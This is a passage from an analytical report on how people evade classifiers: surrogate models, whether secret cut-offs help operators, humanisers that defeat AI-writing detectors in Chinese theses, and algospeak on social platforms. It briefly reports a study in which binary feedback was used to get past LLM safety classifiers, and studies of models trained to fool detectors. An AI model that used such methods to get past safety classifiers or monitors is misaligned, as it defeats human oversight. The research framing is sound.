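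*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* also assumes that the classifier stays the same during the search. If the operator retrains it halfway through, the earlier answers become unreliable, and an operator that monitors repeated queries may cut the search short. Even so, in February 2026 *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that yes-or-no feedback was enough to get past the strongest deployed safety classifiers (models that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system), though the attack triggered many flags.

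### Practising on a stand-in

People who can make only a few queries, or who don't want the operator to notice them, may practise on a surrogate, a stand-in model that imitates the hidden classifier. It is usually trained on examples of the classifier's decisions. A change that works on the surrogate "transfers" if it also works on the real classifier.

A surrogate can agree with the hidden classifier on nearly every ordinary case and still mislead its users, because they aim just inside the boundary, where a small error matters. In the earlier example, 1,000 rule-breaking posts have scores spread evenly from 50 to 100, the filter removes everything at 80 or above, and authors can lower a post's score by up to 15 points. Suppose every author has a surrogate that puts the cut-off at 81. It agrees with the filter on 98% of the unedited posts. But the 300 posts that authors could have brought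 below 80 all end up between 80 and 81, so the filter removes them.

A surrogate that put the cut-off at 79 would harm authors much less. They would take off one point more than necessary, and only the 20 posts between 94 and 95 would lose out, because their authors would wrongly think they could not reach the target.

Ghalme and colleagues tested surrogates in a simulation based on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Each simulated applicant built a surrogate from a sample of other people's details and the decisions on them. The simulation then changed six of the applicant's features, including available credit and number of credit inquiries, in whatever way the surrogate implied was best. When applicants saw 128 examples, some moved towards approval and others in seemingly arbitrary directions. At 1,024 examples, most moved towards approval, but many stopped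 short of the boundary.

Transfer is even less dependable when the surrogate is a different product that was never trained on the hidden classifier's decisions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Attack, Different Judge* that the same added text made one safety classifier miss more and another flag more. The students in Hong Kong avoid this problem if the sellers are honest, because they practise on the same tool that their university will use.

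### Whether secrecy helps the operator

Operators often argue that they must keep their rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change that affects an algorithm's estimate without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. Putting a fitness tracker on the dog to improve a health score is gaming, while exercising to improve it is not. They list several countermoves, including disclosing less about the model and making it harder for outsiders to "ping" the system to see how it responds.

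The article classifies moves and countermoves, and makes only modest policy recommendations. It doesn't recommend secrecy in general. American police, for instance, can't rely on secrecy because they have to document the reasons for an arrest. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a draft by Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, calls the article one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming, but objects that it doesn't go deeply into when disclosure leads to gaming.

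In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) conclude that companies and governments exaggerate the danger that disclosure will let people game algorithms. They argue that gaming requires three conditions. The algorithm has to rely on proxies that are only loosely connected to what the operator cares about, people have to be able to change those proxies, and they have to understand the formula well enough to coordinate the changes. A prisoner who learns that a parole algorithm predicts rearrest can't do much with the information. Operators could therefore disclose what an algorithm predicts, and often where its data come from, without much risk. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect machine-learning systems, because changing the result usually means changing many features together.

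This argument seems stronger for parole and credit than for text, because a prisoner can't rewrite an arrest record, while an author controls every word of a submission. Features of style are also only loosely connected to who wrote an essay. The remaining protection is the formula's complexity, which helps the operator only if people need to understand the formula. A student can edit an essay until the score drops without understanding it, because the tool shows after each edit whether the change helped. So there is a much better case for disclosing what a text classifier is meant to detect than for giving out its scores.

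Ghalme and colleagues go further and argue that secrecy can make the operator itself less accurate. They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{price of opacity} = \text{err}(f,\hat f) - \text{err}(f,f)$$

where *f* is the operator's rule and $\hat f$ is the rule that people believe it uses. The term err(*f*, $\hat f$) is the share of people whom *f* misjudges once they have changed their inputs to suit $\hat f$. If the price is positive, the operator would make fewer mistakes by publishing. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with being the first to show that this can happen.

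Whether secrecy makes the operator's decisions more or less accurate depends on who misjudges the rule. Someone who knows the rule does at least as well as someone who guesses, so secrecy can turn approvals into refusals but not the reverse. The decisions become less accurate if the people who lose their approval deserved it, and more accurate if they didn't.

A variant of the worked example shows both outcomes. Suppose 400 rule-breaking posts initially score from 80 to 100 and 300 acceptable posts score from 65 to 80, with scores spread evenly within each range. Each author can then edit their post to lower its score by up to 15 points. The table gives the number of wrong decisions.

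| Operator's cut-off | Published | Hidden, authors guess 1 point too high | Hidden, authors guess 1 point too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, which ignores editing | 300 | 0 | 280 |
| 65, which allows for editing | 0 | 300 | 20 |

Keeping the cut-off secret can help an operator a lot when it is set at 80, because everyone who needs to edit is a rule-breaker. Once the operator has moved the cut-off to 65, secrecy can only hurt, because the operator relies on honest authors to lower their scores by the right amount, and secrecy makes that difficult.

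Ghalme and colleagues prove a more general condition. Publishing is better whenever the share of people who lose an approval through secrecy exceeds a threshold. To get the threshold, the error rate of the best possible published rule is added to the amount by which the operator's own rule falls short of it, and the sum is doubled. If the best rule misjudges 3% of people and the operator's rule misjudges 4%, the threshold is 8%. The condition is easiest to meet when the published rule would be nearly perfect, which is not usually the case in moderation.

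In the loan simulation, the operator used a rule designed to account for strategic changes by applicants. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples and about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants were denied loans they would have received under a published rule. One applicant's original details were good enough for approval, but she changed them because nearly all of the people she could learn from had failed to get a loan. She was rejected as a result of the change.

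The borrowers' changes were simulated, and "deserving" means that Prosper's own risk score was favourable, not that the person repaid the loan. The simulated applicants also aimed exactly for the boundary their surrogate predicted. More cautious applicants would aim further past it and fall short less often, so the effect might well be smaller in practice.

The Kenyan experiment observed real people, and its results support keeping the rule secret. Even the manipulation-resistant rule, which allowed for changes in behaviour as the cut-off of 65 does, was less accurate when participants could see it. However, Ghalme and colleagues' mechanism had less scope to affect these results, because the payments had no cut-off that people could fall just short of.

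Secrecy can also make it harder for an operator to improve its rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models an operator that judges people one at a time and updates its rule as it goes. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as university applicants look at past years' cut-offs. The paper finds that in the worst case this multiplies the operator's mistakes by a factor that depends on the circumstances.

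One factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes how slowly people forget old rules. If each rule carries 90% of the weight of the one after it, the factor is 10. The other factor is the largest number of different original inputs that people could turn into the same altered input. This number matters when the rule is hidden, because some people who won't get across the boundary change their inputs anyway, and the operator has to learn from an altered input that could have come from many different originals. If those people could see the rule and see that they won't get across, they would have no reason to change anything, and the operator would receive their original input.

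These limits apply to the worst possible sequence of people. They also assume that the operator doesn't randomise, that some available rule would classify everyone correctly, and that the operator learns the right answer after every decision. A platform that wrongly leaves a post up may never find out, so the multipliers aren't forecasts for a moderation system. But failed edits would presumably make a platform's training data less informative too.

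Secrecy is most useful to an operator when the people who would use the information are mostly breaking the rule, when they get few chances to test the classifier, and when the operator hasn't already tightened its cut-off to allow for their edits. It tends to do harm when many honest people have to adjust what they submit in order to pass. Secrecy also becomes less useful over time because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions, as Ghalme and colleagues note Hardt and colleagues had warned. A spammer with thousands of submissions can learn much more this way than someone who appeals against the removal of a single post.

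## Passing without changing what is measured: AI-writing detectors

Suppose a university wants students to write their own theses, and it runs each thesis through a detector that estimates how much of the text a machine wrote. Students who fail the check can throw out a chapter that came from a chatbot and write a new one themselves. The score falls because the thesis contains less machine-written text. This is improvement, meaning that the score and the thing it should measure both change. Students can also put the chapter through a humaniser, a tool that rewrites machine-written text so that detectors read it as human. The score may fall, but a machine still wrote the chapter, so this is gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's sense.

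Another student may have written every word of her thesis and still had it flagged by the detector. If she swaps out technical terms until it passes, that also counts as gaming under the definition, because the thesis's authorship hasn't changed. But her edits correct a false positive, whereas the humaniser creates a false negative. In both cases the university sees a thesis with an acceptable score.

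An author can often make a social media post acceptable by editing it. Editing a machine-written chapter does much less to make it acceptable, because a machine still wrote the original. AI-writing detectors are therefore a good test of the assumption that people can cross a classifier's boundary with little effort and still get what they wanted.

### What detectors measure

Commercial detectors analyse statistical features such as perplexity and burstiness, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law told Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency. Perplexity describes how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *n* words of a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

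$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a language model gives four words a probability of 0.5 each, their perplexity is 2. Replacing one of them with a word of probability 0.02 raises the perplexity to about 4.5, if the other probabilities stay the same. Burstiness is variation in rhythm, such as between long and short sentences. These detectors rely on machine prose being fluent and even, so an unexpected word or a chopped-up sentence can lower a text's AI score without changing its argument.

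Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. According to Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks*, the company behind CNKI, a large Chinese academic database that sells AI detection, says it looks for differences in average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and text structure. A writer can change all of these.

A plagiarism check finds an existing text that overlaps with the student's, and anyone can compare the two. Wang Feng of East China Normal University pointed out to Xinhua that an AI detector has no source text to show. It can also flag people who write in the style it looks for. Some Chinese platforms rated passages by Lu Xun and Zhu Ziqing, two classic authors of the early twentieth century, as more than 80% AI-generated. Wang says this is because the conventions detectors treat as signs of AI largely come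 from classic literature. Language models have probably also seen these famous passages in training, which would make the passages unusually easy to predict. If so, these ratings are weak evidence of how often detectors flag an ordinary student's own writing.

### The "AI rate" in Chinese theses

Many Chinese universities now limit a thesis's "AI rate", the percentage that a detector attributes to AI. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, interviewed dozens of that year's graduates and found that many universities set the limit between 20% and 40% for undergraduates, and often lower for postgraduates. A university can bar a thesis over the limit from its defence even if it passes the plagiarism check. Students therefore have a strong incentive to get below the limit, though not at every university. Li Juan, a law professor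 at Central South University, says in *Experts wary of AI-driven content tool* (Li, 2025) that her university treats the rate as a reference for supervisors, who make the final decision.

Students respond by editing and checking again. One student's thesis still had an AI rate of 30% after five rounds of revision. A postgraduate in central China told Hu and Zhang that a detector had flagged detailed descriptions of the student's own experiments, and that revisions and retests cost 780 yuan (about $110) before the thesis passed. Wen Suyu, a final-year student in Guangdong, spent eight hours editing a dissertation of nearly 30,000 characters and lowered its rate from 17% to 14%. She then paid a service 360 yuan ($50), which lowered it to 7%. Her university hadn't introduced a detection system yet, but she was worried about a spot check.

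Some students do much better by editing by hand. Cao, a student in Jiangxi, helped her roommate cut her rate from 50% to almost zero within two weeks, partly by removing words such as "firstly" from the start of sentences. Cao believes that CNKI's algorithm looks at how sentences begin and end. She may be wrong, but she could see whether the rate fell. Sixth Tone found more than 10,000 posts with such tips on one social app, so a trick that works for one student can reach many others.

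Others pay for the rewriting. Li found hundreds of services on Chinese shopping platforms offering "AIGC rate reduction" (AIGC stands for AI-generated content). One shop charged 32 yuan to rewrite a 5,000-word thesis and made more than 50 sales a day. Luo Xueming, an expert at a technology institute in Guangdong, said that the "manual modification" these shops advertise is mostly done by AI too.

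The services don't always work. One woman reportedly paid 3,000 yuan to lower her thesis's AI rate from 70% to the required 20%, but her school's tool then showed 60%. Detectors disagree with each other, so a low rate on the seller's tool may not predict a low rate on the school's. Wen's dissertation scored 17% on one system and almost 0% on CNKI. Wang Feng says that even the same platform can give the same paper different results at different times. Hu and Zhang's newspaper, Yicai, submitted an article written entirely by the Chinese AI model DeepSeek to several commercial detectors, and one gave it an AI rate of zero. Because results vary this much, the resold detector reports described in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) are worth paying for, as long as they come from the tool the university uses.

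Students who say they wrote their own theses also describe removing professional terminology, rearranging paragraphs and changing their style, which sometimes lowered the rate but left the thesis less coherent. A law graduate in Zhejiang said supervisors rarely suggest substantive changes to a final draft, because even a small change could push it over the limit.

All of this comes from interviews, and nobody checked who wrote the text. A student who relied heavily on AI has a strong reason to blame the detector. Li Juan estimated that 60 to 80% of students had used AI in their 2025 theses, for anything from refining sentences to composing large portions. These accounts are good evidence that students and sellers direct a lot of effort at a published number. Like the resold reports in Hong Kong, they can't show whether the detectors have become less accurate.

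Whether an edit counts as gaming depends on what the university wants to limit. Wang Feng's university initially limited directly generated text to 20%, counting only text that students used unchanged. A student who thoroughly reworks a chatbot's draft complies with that rule, but would be gaming the detector at a university that wants students to write every sentence themselves. Zhang Linghan says universities adopted percentage limits because they are easy to administer and can deter students, but that the numbers lack strong scientific support.

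### Whether theses bunch below the limit

If students edit their theses until they pass and then stop, final scores should cluster at 18% or 19% where the limit is 20%. There seems to be no English-language study of this. It would be fairly simple to test, because limits differ between universities. Final scores should cluster just under 20% at one university and just under 30% at another, while scores from the first check of each thesis should show no such cluster.

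Reports from Turnitin, a detector that many universities outside China use, would be little help for plotting scores just below 20%. According to UNE, an Australian university, the reports show an asterisk instead of a number when the score is between 1% and 19%, to avoid false positives.

The pile just below the limit might also be small even if nearly everyone adapts. Sixth Tone found that sellers typically charged 150 yuan to bring a 10,000-character text from 40% to below 10%, and 180 yuan to bring it below 5%. Both results are well below a 20% limit, and the lower one costs only 30 yuan more. Like the Colombian officials who wrote in 31, customers therefore have little reason to stop just under the limit. Students who edit by hand have more reason to stop there, since Wen needed eight hours to lower a score by three points. But they also have a reason to leave a margin, because the detector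 may give a different result next week.

### Three experiments with rewritten text

In an experiment, researchers know which texts a machine wrote, so they can count how many of these a detector misses before and after rewriting.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) started with 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Four AI models each wrote a matching set. The researchers scored all the passages with three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an older open one. They then put every AI passage through the commercial humaniser StealthGPT, on its default setting, and scored the results again.

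Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off that worked best for each detector and genre on the unaltered passages, but they don't state which cut-offs they used for the humanised ones. If they kept the same cut-offs, Pangram had an advantage on short texts, because a restaurant review needed a score of only 0.002 to count as AI. A low cut-off can't explain Pangram's results on long texts, though. Its best cut-off for novels was practically 1, and it still caught every humanised excerpt.

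In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used a much weaker rewriter, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They had it lightly rewrite 200 AI-written answers from each of two question-and-answer collections, then heavily rewrite the results. Five detectors, all trained on one of the collections, scored each version with a cut-off of 0.5.

Four of the detectors still caught every lightly rewritten text from the collection they had trained on. The fifth, DistilBERT, dropped from 99.5% to 89.5%, although the paper says light rewriting never made texts harder to detect. On the other collection, light rewriting tended to make texts easier to catch, and one detector's rate rose from 93% to 99.5%. Baidya and colleagues think the small model that did the rewriting added wording patterns of its own. Heavy rewriting lowered detection rates, but the detectors still caught most texts.

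Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each abstract: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the full article as context, and one newly written from the article alone. The researchers scored all versions with Pangram and GPTZero at a cut-off of 0.5, before and after running them through Undetectable AI, a commercial humaniser.

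The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector missed. For Baidya and colleagues, it covers only the collection the detectors were trained on.

| Experiment | Rewriter | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| | | OriginalityAI | 0–4% | 2–21% |
| | | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Baidya and colleagues | Small open model, heavy rewriting | Five research detectors | 0–0.5% | 9–33% |
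| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 14–19% | 97–98.5% |
| | | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |

The figures before humanising are high in Karr and colleagues' study because two of the three versions were polished human abstracts. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, but it flagged 64% of the lightly polished ones from the older period and 80% of those from the newer one. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is more likely to be punished than evasion. This conclusion goes a little far, because the prompt told Gemini to make the prose sound more human and required at least some changes. Many universities would object to such editing even if they allow a grammar check.

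The comparison still reveals an odd incentive to use more AI. Someone whose AI-polished abstract was flagged can pass by running it through a second AI tool, which adds machine wording but lowers the detector's score.

Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–2015. Among the recent originals, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Some of the recent authors may have used AI, so the flags aren't confirmed false positives.

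### Scores that jump across the cut-off

The average scores reported by Baidya and colleagues suggest that the heavily rewritten texts that detectors missed scored clearly as human. Baidya and colleagues say instead that heavy rewriting moved texts towards the uncertain region around 0.5. One detector, BERT, caught 87% of the heavily rewritten texts, and the average score of all of them was 0.87. If the missed 13% had scored around 0.45 and the rest close to 1, the average would have been about 0.93. An average of 0.87 fits caught texts scoring almost 1 and missed ones almost 0. The average score also matches the share of texts caught for the other four detectors, and the squared errors in the paper fit this reading too.

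The commercial detectors seem to behave similarly. Once humanised, the recent abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study averaged 0.03 to 0.04 on Pangram, and the 3% of texts that Pangram still caught could account for most of that average. Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 hardly changed how many original abstracts either detector flagged. In Jabarian and Imas's data, GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9.

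In the worked example with posts, authors stopped just under the cut-off, but with AI-writing detectors a rewrite mostly either fails or scores far below it. Scores are therefore unlikely to bunch just below 0.5, and an operator would have to retrain the detector to catch the missed texts, because lowering the cut-off a little wouldn't be enough. A thesis's AI rate can still fall gradually if the detector judges each passage separately, because a student can get passages below the cut-off one at a time.

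### Why the results differ

The tool that does the rewriting matters a great deal. Baidya and colleagues used a small general-purpose model, whereas Karr and colleagues used a product built to evade detectors. The best comparison comes from a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial humanisers on the same 33 texts and scores the results with the same seven commercial detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) gives the results for October 2026. On average, the detectors rated the weakest tool's output 13% likely to be human and the strongest tool's output 96% likely.

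The weakest tool was Undetectable AI, although it got more than 96% of abstracts past both detectors in Karr and colleagues' study. The two tests used different source texts and sets of detectors, and perhaps different versions or settings of the tool. A humaniser's success in one test is evidently a poor predictor of its success in another.

Evasion rates also depend on the detector. Jabarian and Imas ran the same StealthGPT output through every detector, and GPTZero missed at least a quarter of it in every genre, while Pangram missed at most 5%. Pangram's near-perfect result in 2025 and near-total failure in 2026 involved different humanisers and different versions of Pangram, so comparing them can't show whether Pangram got worse or the later humaniser was stronger. Detector and humaniser companies both update their products, and detectors that adjust to new text can recover some of their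 lost accuracy.

The same rewriting can help one detector and hurt another. Wang and colleagues ran an open humaniser on AI-written versions of US government texts. They measured how often a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. After humanising, this rose from 0.54 to 0.65 for Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity. It fell from 0.94 to 0.86 for Jev, a general-purpose decision model that the researchers asked who had written the text. Jev still did better than Binoculars, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it called 24% of the human originals AI.

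The kind of text may also matter. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher. Undetectable AI reduced both, cutting the share of long words from 18% to 14%. It can remove more of these words from an abstract than from a restaurant review, which has few. Karr and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish how the tool evades detection, but the Chinese students who deleted professional terminology made a similar change.

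A miss rate therefore describes one humaniser, one detector and one kind of text at a particular time. A student who can't see the university's detector buys a humaniser without knowing whether it will work, as the woman who paid 3,000 yuan discovered.

### Models trained against a detector

Two research teams trained language models to produce text that detectors rate as human. Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, report that 65 of 66 texts from their best model passed the detector they had trained it against when the model had up to ten attempts per text, and 39 passed when it had one. Before training, one of 66 passed.

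Tommasel and Rodriguez entered two models in the 2026 ELOQUENT contest, where teams submit texts to unseen detectors supplied by other teams through a companion contest, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*. Their entries came sixth and seventh. They conclude that success against a single detector transfers only partly to others. Training had also shortened the average text from 551 words to 374 and made the vocabulary less varied, so the model had mostly learnt to write more simply.

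In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found much stronger transfer. They set four open detectors to each flag 1% of human texts, and the detectors then caught an average of 2.4% of the rewritten AI texts. The two detectors that weren't used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9%. However, the four detectors weren't very good even before the rewriting, when they scored a random AI text above a random human one only 79% of the time on average. The researchers didn't test any commercial detectors, so the result is weak evidence about the ones that universities buy.

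### What a humanised text loses

A low score is worth less if the tool has ruined the text. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanised abstracts kept their meaning, and the tool had made the texts 27% longer on average. Wang and colleagues checked some details in the outputs from the October leaderboard. The sources were AI-written essays, blog posts, marketing copy, business emails, discussion posts and news articles. A program listed each source's numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and passages in quotation marks, then looked for them in the rewritten version.

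Of the 33 sources, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped something in 35% to 65% of those texts. The sample is small, and the uncertainty range for the best tools is 18% to 57%. In the previous month, with different sources, the range was 19% to 50%.

Much of the damage was to quotations. Every tool reworded or dropped at least 11 of the 15 quoted passages, but only six of the 15 were statements by named people. The others included sample lines for requesting a promotion, and rewording one of those doesn't make the text false. The tools altered a number or name in 11% to 58% of the documents, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least a fifth.

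The program reports some changes that don't affect the meaning and misses some that do. It counts "two decades" becoming "twenty years" as an alteration, but it missed a rewrite that changed "rest 2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. An AI system that audited a sample agreed with 26 of 31 reported changes, and no person checked any of them.

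It also doesn't test for invented claims. Jabarian and Imas print examples of StealthGPT's output. In one, a news story about a bill that the North Dakota Senate voted down, the humanised version blames "a recent court loss" that the source doesn't mention. In another, StealthGPT added a recommendation that it attributed to the Mayo Clinic in 2017. Both rewrites could have kept every original number and name and still contained a falsehood.

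Among the 11 tools, those that altered more details tended to evade detection better, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. WriteHuman, which evaded detection best, altered a number or name in 11 of 19 documents. UndetectedGPT did so in only four, and the detectors still gave its output an average probability of 87% of being human. The open humaniser kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the government texts, but it was tested on different texts, so the results aren't directly comparable.

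A student who wrote their own thesis knows the material well enough to compare the two versions and restore the right number. A student who had a chatbot write it, and never learnt the subject, may not notice the errors until an examiner asks. Someone posting a fake product review can ignore them, because readers are unlikely to check.

Poor style is harder to repair. Customers of the Chinese services complained about fragmented sentences and inconsistent logic, and Wen said the version she paid 360 yuan for "did not resemble human language at all". A student in her position has to rewrite the text by hand and pay for another check, because the rewriting may push the rate back up.

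## Evading or complying: moderation on social platforms

A Facebook user whose comment is removed has more choices than a student whose thesis fails an AI check, who still has to hand in a thesis. The user can reword a threat until the filter misses it, stop making threats, or stop commenting. Other users, who have broken no rule, change their wording to follow a rule they wrongly believe the platform has. All four responses change what reaches the classifier, but only the first, evasion, makes it less accurate.

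The invented platform from the start of the report shows why these responses are hard to tell apart. At a cut-off of 0.80 its filter removes 150 of 200 rule-breaking posts. Suppose 40 of the authors it would have caught all respond in the same way. (In the last row, the 40 authors are people whose posts were acceptable anyway.)

| What 40 authors do | Rule-breaking posts submitted | Removed | Missed |
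|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Evade the filter | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Comply with the rule | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| Leave the platform | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| Avoid a rule that doesn't exist | 200 | 150 | 50 |

Removals fall by 40 whether the authors evade, comply or leave, so a platform that counts only removals can't tell which has happened. The share of violations that the filter catches is also a poor guide. It falls from 75% to 69% when authors comply, because the filter would have caught everyone who gave up. The count of missed posts distinguishes evasion from compliance or leaving, but to estimate it someone has to check a sample of the posts that stayed up.

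### Misspelt hashtags on Instagram

Some of the best evidence of evasion concerns a very crude filter. In 2012 Instagram began to restrict hashtags that people used to promote eating disorders, blocking searches for some and putting warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 in *#thyghgapp* (2016), whose title is one of the misspellings they found. Users kept posting under altered versions of the restricted tags, and the alterations became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher in the communities that used the variants.

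According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. This comparison doesn't support the headline's further claim that banning words "makes it worse". The people most attached to a community are presumably the first to learn its new spelling, so they might have been more active and more unwell even without a ban.

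*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of over two million Instagram posts, found that unusual spellings grew more frequent over time. It also notes that distinctive spelling helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. So a variant may start as a way around the ban and then spread as a sign of membership. Counting misspellings can't separate the first use, which is adaptation, from the second, which is closer to natural drift.

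A hashtag ban is also about the easiest boundary to cross. It works like a list, anyone can test a spelling by searching for it, and changing one letter takes a second. The only real difficulty is that other members have to find the new tag. A classifier that also used the photograph and caption would be less affected by a changed tag. The Instagram studies are therefore good evidence that people will evade moderation when it takes almost no effort, but weak evidence about trained classifiers.

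Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags and showing them links to organisations that could help. This would remove the reason to misspell the tags, but it would also make the material easier to find.

### What TikTok creators believe they are avoiding

Algospeak is altered or coded wording that people use to get past automated moderation, commonly "seggs" for sex and "unalive" for kill. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) reports interviews from mid-2022 with 19 creators in the United States, Britain and Canada. The researchers listed 70 algospeak terms, searched TikTok for them and contacted people who used them, so the interviews can show why these creators use algospeak but not how common it is.

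Most of the 19 creators said that TikTok had found them in breach of its guidelines at least once and had removed their videos, temporarily stopped them from uploading or banned their accounts. They described all of the content as harmless. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense said TikTok always took the posts down as hate speech, and began to write the letter "f" followed by a baguette emoji instead, while a sex educator used a peach emoji.

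If the creators are right that their removed videos were harmless, their rewording corrects false positives, as a wrongly flagged student's edits do. But nobody checked the videos against TikTok's rules, and creators have a reason to call a removed video harmless. Anyone else can also use the new words. Once sex educators and people selling pornography both write "seggs", a filter that ignores the word may miss the pornography, and one trained to block it will also remove the lessons.

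Creators usually judged whether algospeak worked by whether the video stayed up, which is weak evidence because many videos would have stayed up without it. One creator posted a video about LGBTQ issues eleven times, believing that TikTok had suppressed the first ten. The last version, which contained a lot of algospeak, reached the main feed. The rewording may have worked, but if TikTok's decisions vary between uploads, posting repeatedly could have had the same result.

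A few creators doubted there was anything to avoid, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". These creators suggested that people whose videos get fewer views than expected wrongly conclude that TikTok has secretly restricted them.

Other creators thought TikTok's moderation really was acting on their words and that it learnt from their evasions. In their experience it soon recognised respellings such as "s3x", while new words such as "unalive" worked for longer, until they became popular. Some creators moved on to emoji, gestures and whispering. Several resented the effort, and one complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making genuine, helpful content. Getting a single word past the classifier therefore takes little effort, but the effort adds up for someone who posts every day and has to keep changing their vocabulary.

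### Altered captions in 200,000 film recaps

Interviews with 19 people can't measure how often creators alter words. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined captions from 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually to a much larger following. The genre suits this question because the narrators talk constantly and film plots often involve murder.

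Zhao looked only for terms in which the creator had replaced Chinese characters with Latin letters. The word 麻药 (anaesthetic), for example, becomes 麻y. Zhao used a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what each altered term stood for, and manual checking reduced the suggestions to a dictionary of 2,067 terms. The study doesn't count emoji, omitted words or euphemisms, so its figures are minimums.

About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an alteration. Creators altered 5.5% of the words about killing, 4.3% of those about drugs and poison, and 3.5% of those about weapons, compared with about 2.7% across all topics. Such low rates would be surprising if a filter reliably penalized the unaltered words, unless the penalty was hard for creators to notice, such as fewer views. The rate also varied by channel, and 30% of the channels altered more than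 a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

Zhao had no records of what any platform removed or demoted, which makes it harder to establish whether the creators were avoiding real moderation. The videos also came from YouTube, while the moderation the creators feared was probably Douyin's.

Douyin says that many of the words creators avoid are allowed. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said informally that the restrictions apply to online selling and not to ordinary users. He called it a rumour that people have to write "mi" (rice) instead of "money". The company also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. If both claims are true, altering a word achieves nothing, because Douyin either allows the original or can moderate the altered version too. But Douyin wants people to stop using algospeak, so its assurances aren't proof.

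Before posting, creators can also run their captions through commercial checkers that flag risky words. Zhao restored the original wording in a 5% sample of the captions and ran it through two of these tools. They flagged 61 of the 171 terms that creators had altered. Most of their flags, 947 from one tool and 3,116 from the other, were for words that creators had left alone. Toolmakers may exaggerate the danger to make their checkers seem useful, so the mismatch doesn't show that creators are wrong. But it does suggest that creators and toolmakers haven't all worked out the same list of forbidden words.

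At least one rule is real, since China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and Chinese platforms enforce it strictly against merchants. Creators altered superlatives and words like "first" more than 10,000 times in the recaps, although most of these words described a plot and did not advertise anything.

Some creators interrupt a recap to promote a product, which gives them more reason to worry about this law. In the 498 videos with such an advertisement, they altered 3.0% of the superlatives, compared with 2.2% in videos without one that the same channels posted on the same day. They altered other sensitive words less often in the videos with advertisements: 2.6% of words about drugs and poison, compared with 5.4% in the videos without, and 1.3% of words about the police, compared with 3.3%. Creators seem to have been more careful where a written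 rule applied and less careful elsewhere, whereas Zhao had expected those with money at stake to alter more words in general. However, only 26 channels carried these advertisements, so a few creators' habits could account for much of the difference.

Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms actually moderate, and blames a lack of trust in platforms. The evidence supports part of this, since creators clearly extend the advertising rule to plots it was never meant to cover and ignore Douyin's assurances. But we can't tell from the study how many of the alterations hid a word from a working filter. To find out, someone would have to post matching videos with and without the altered word and compare what happened to them.

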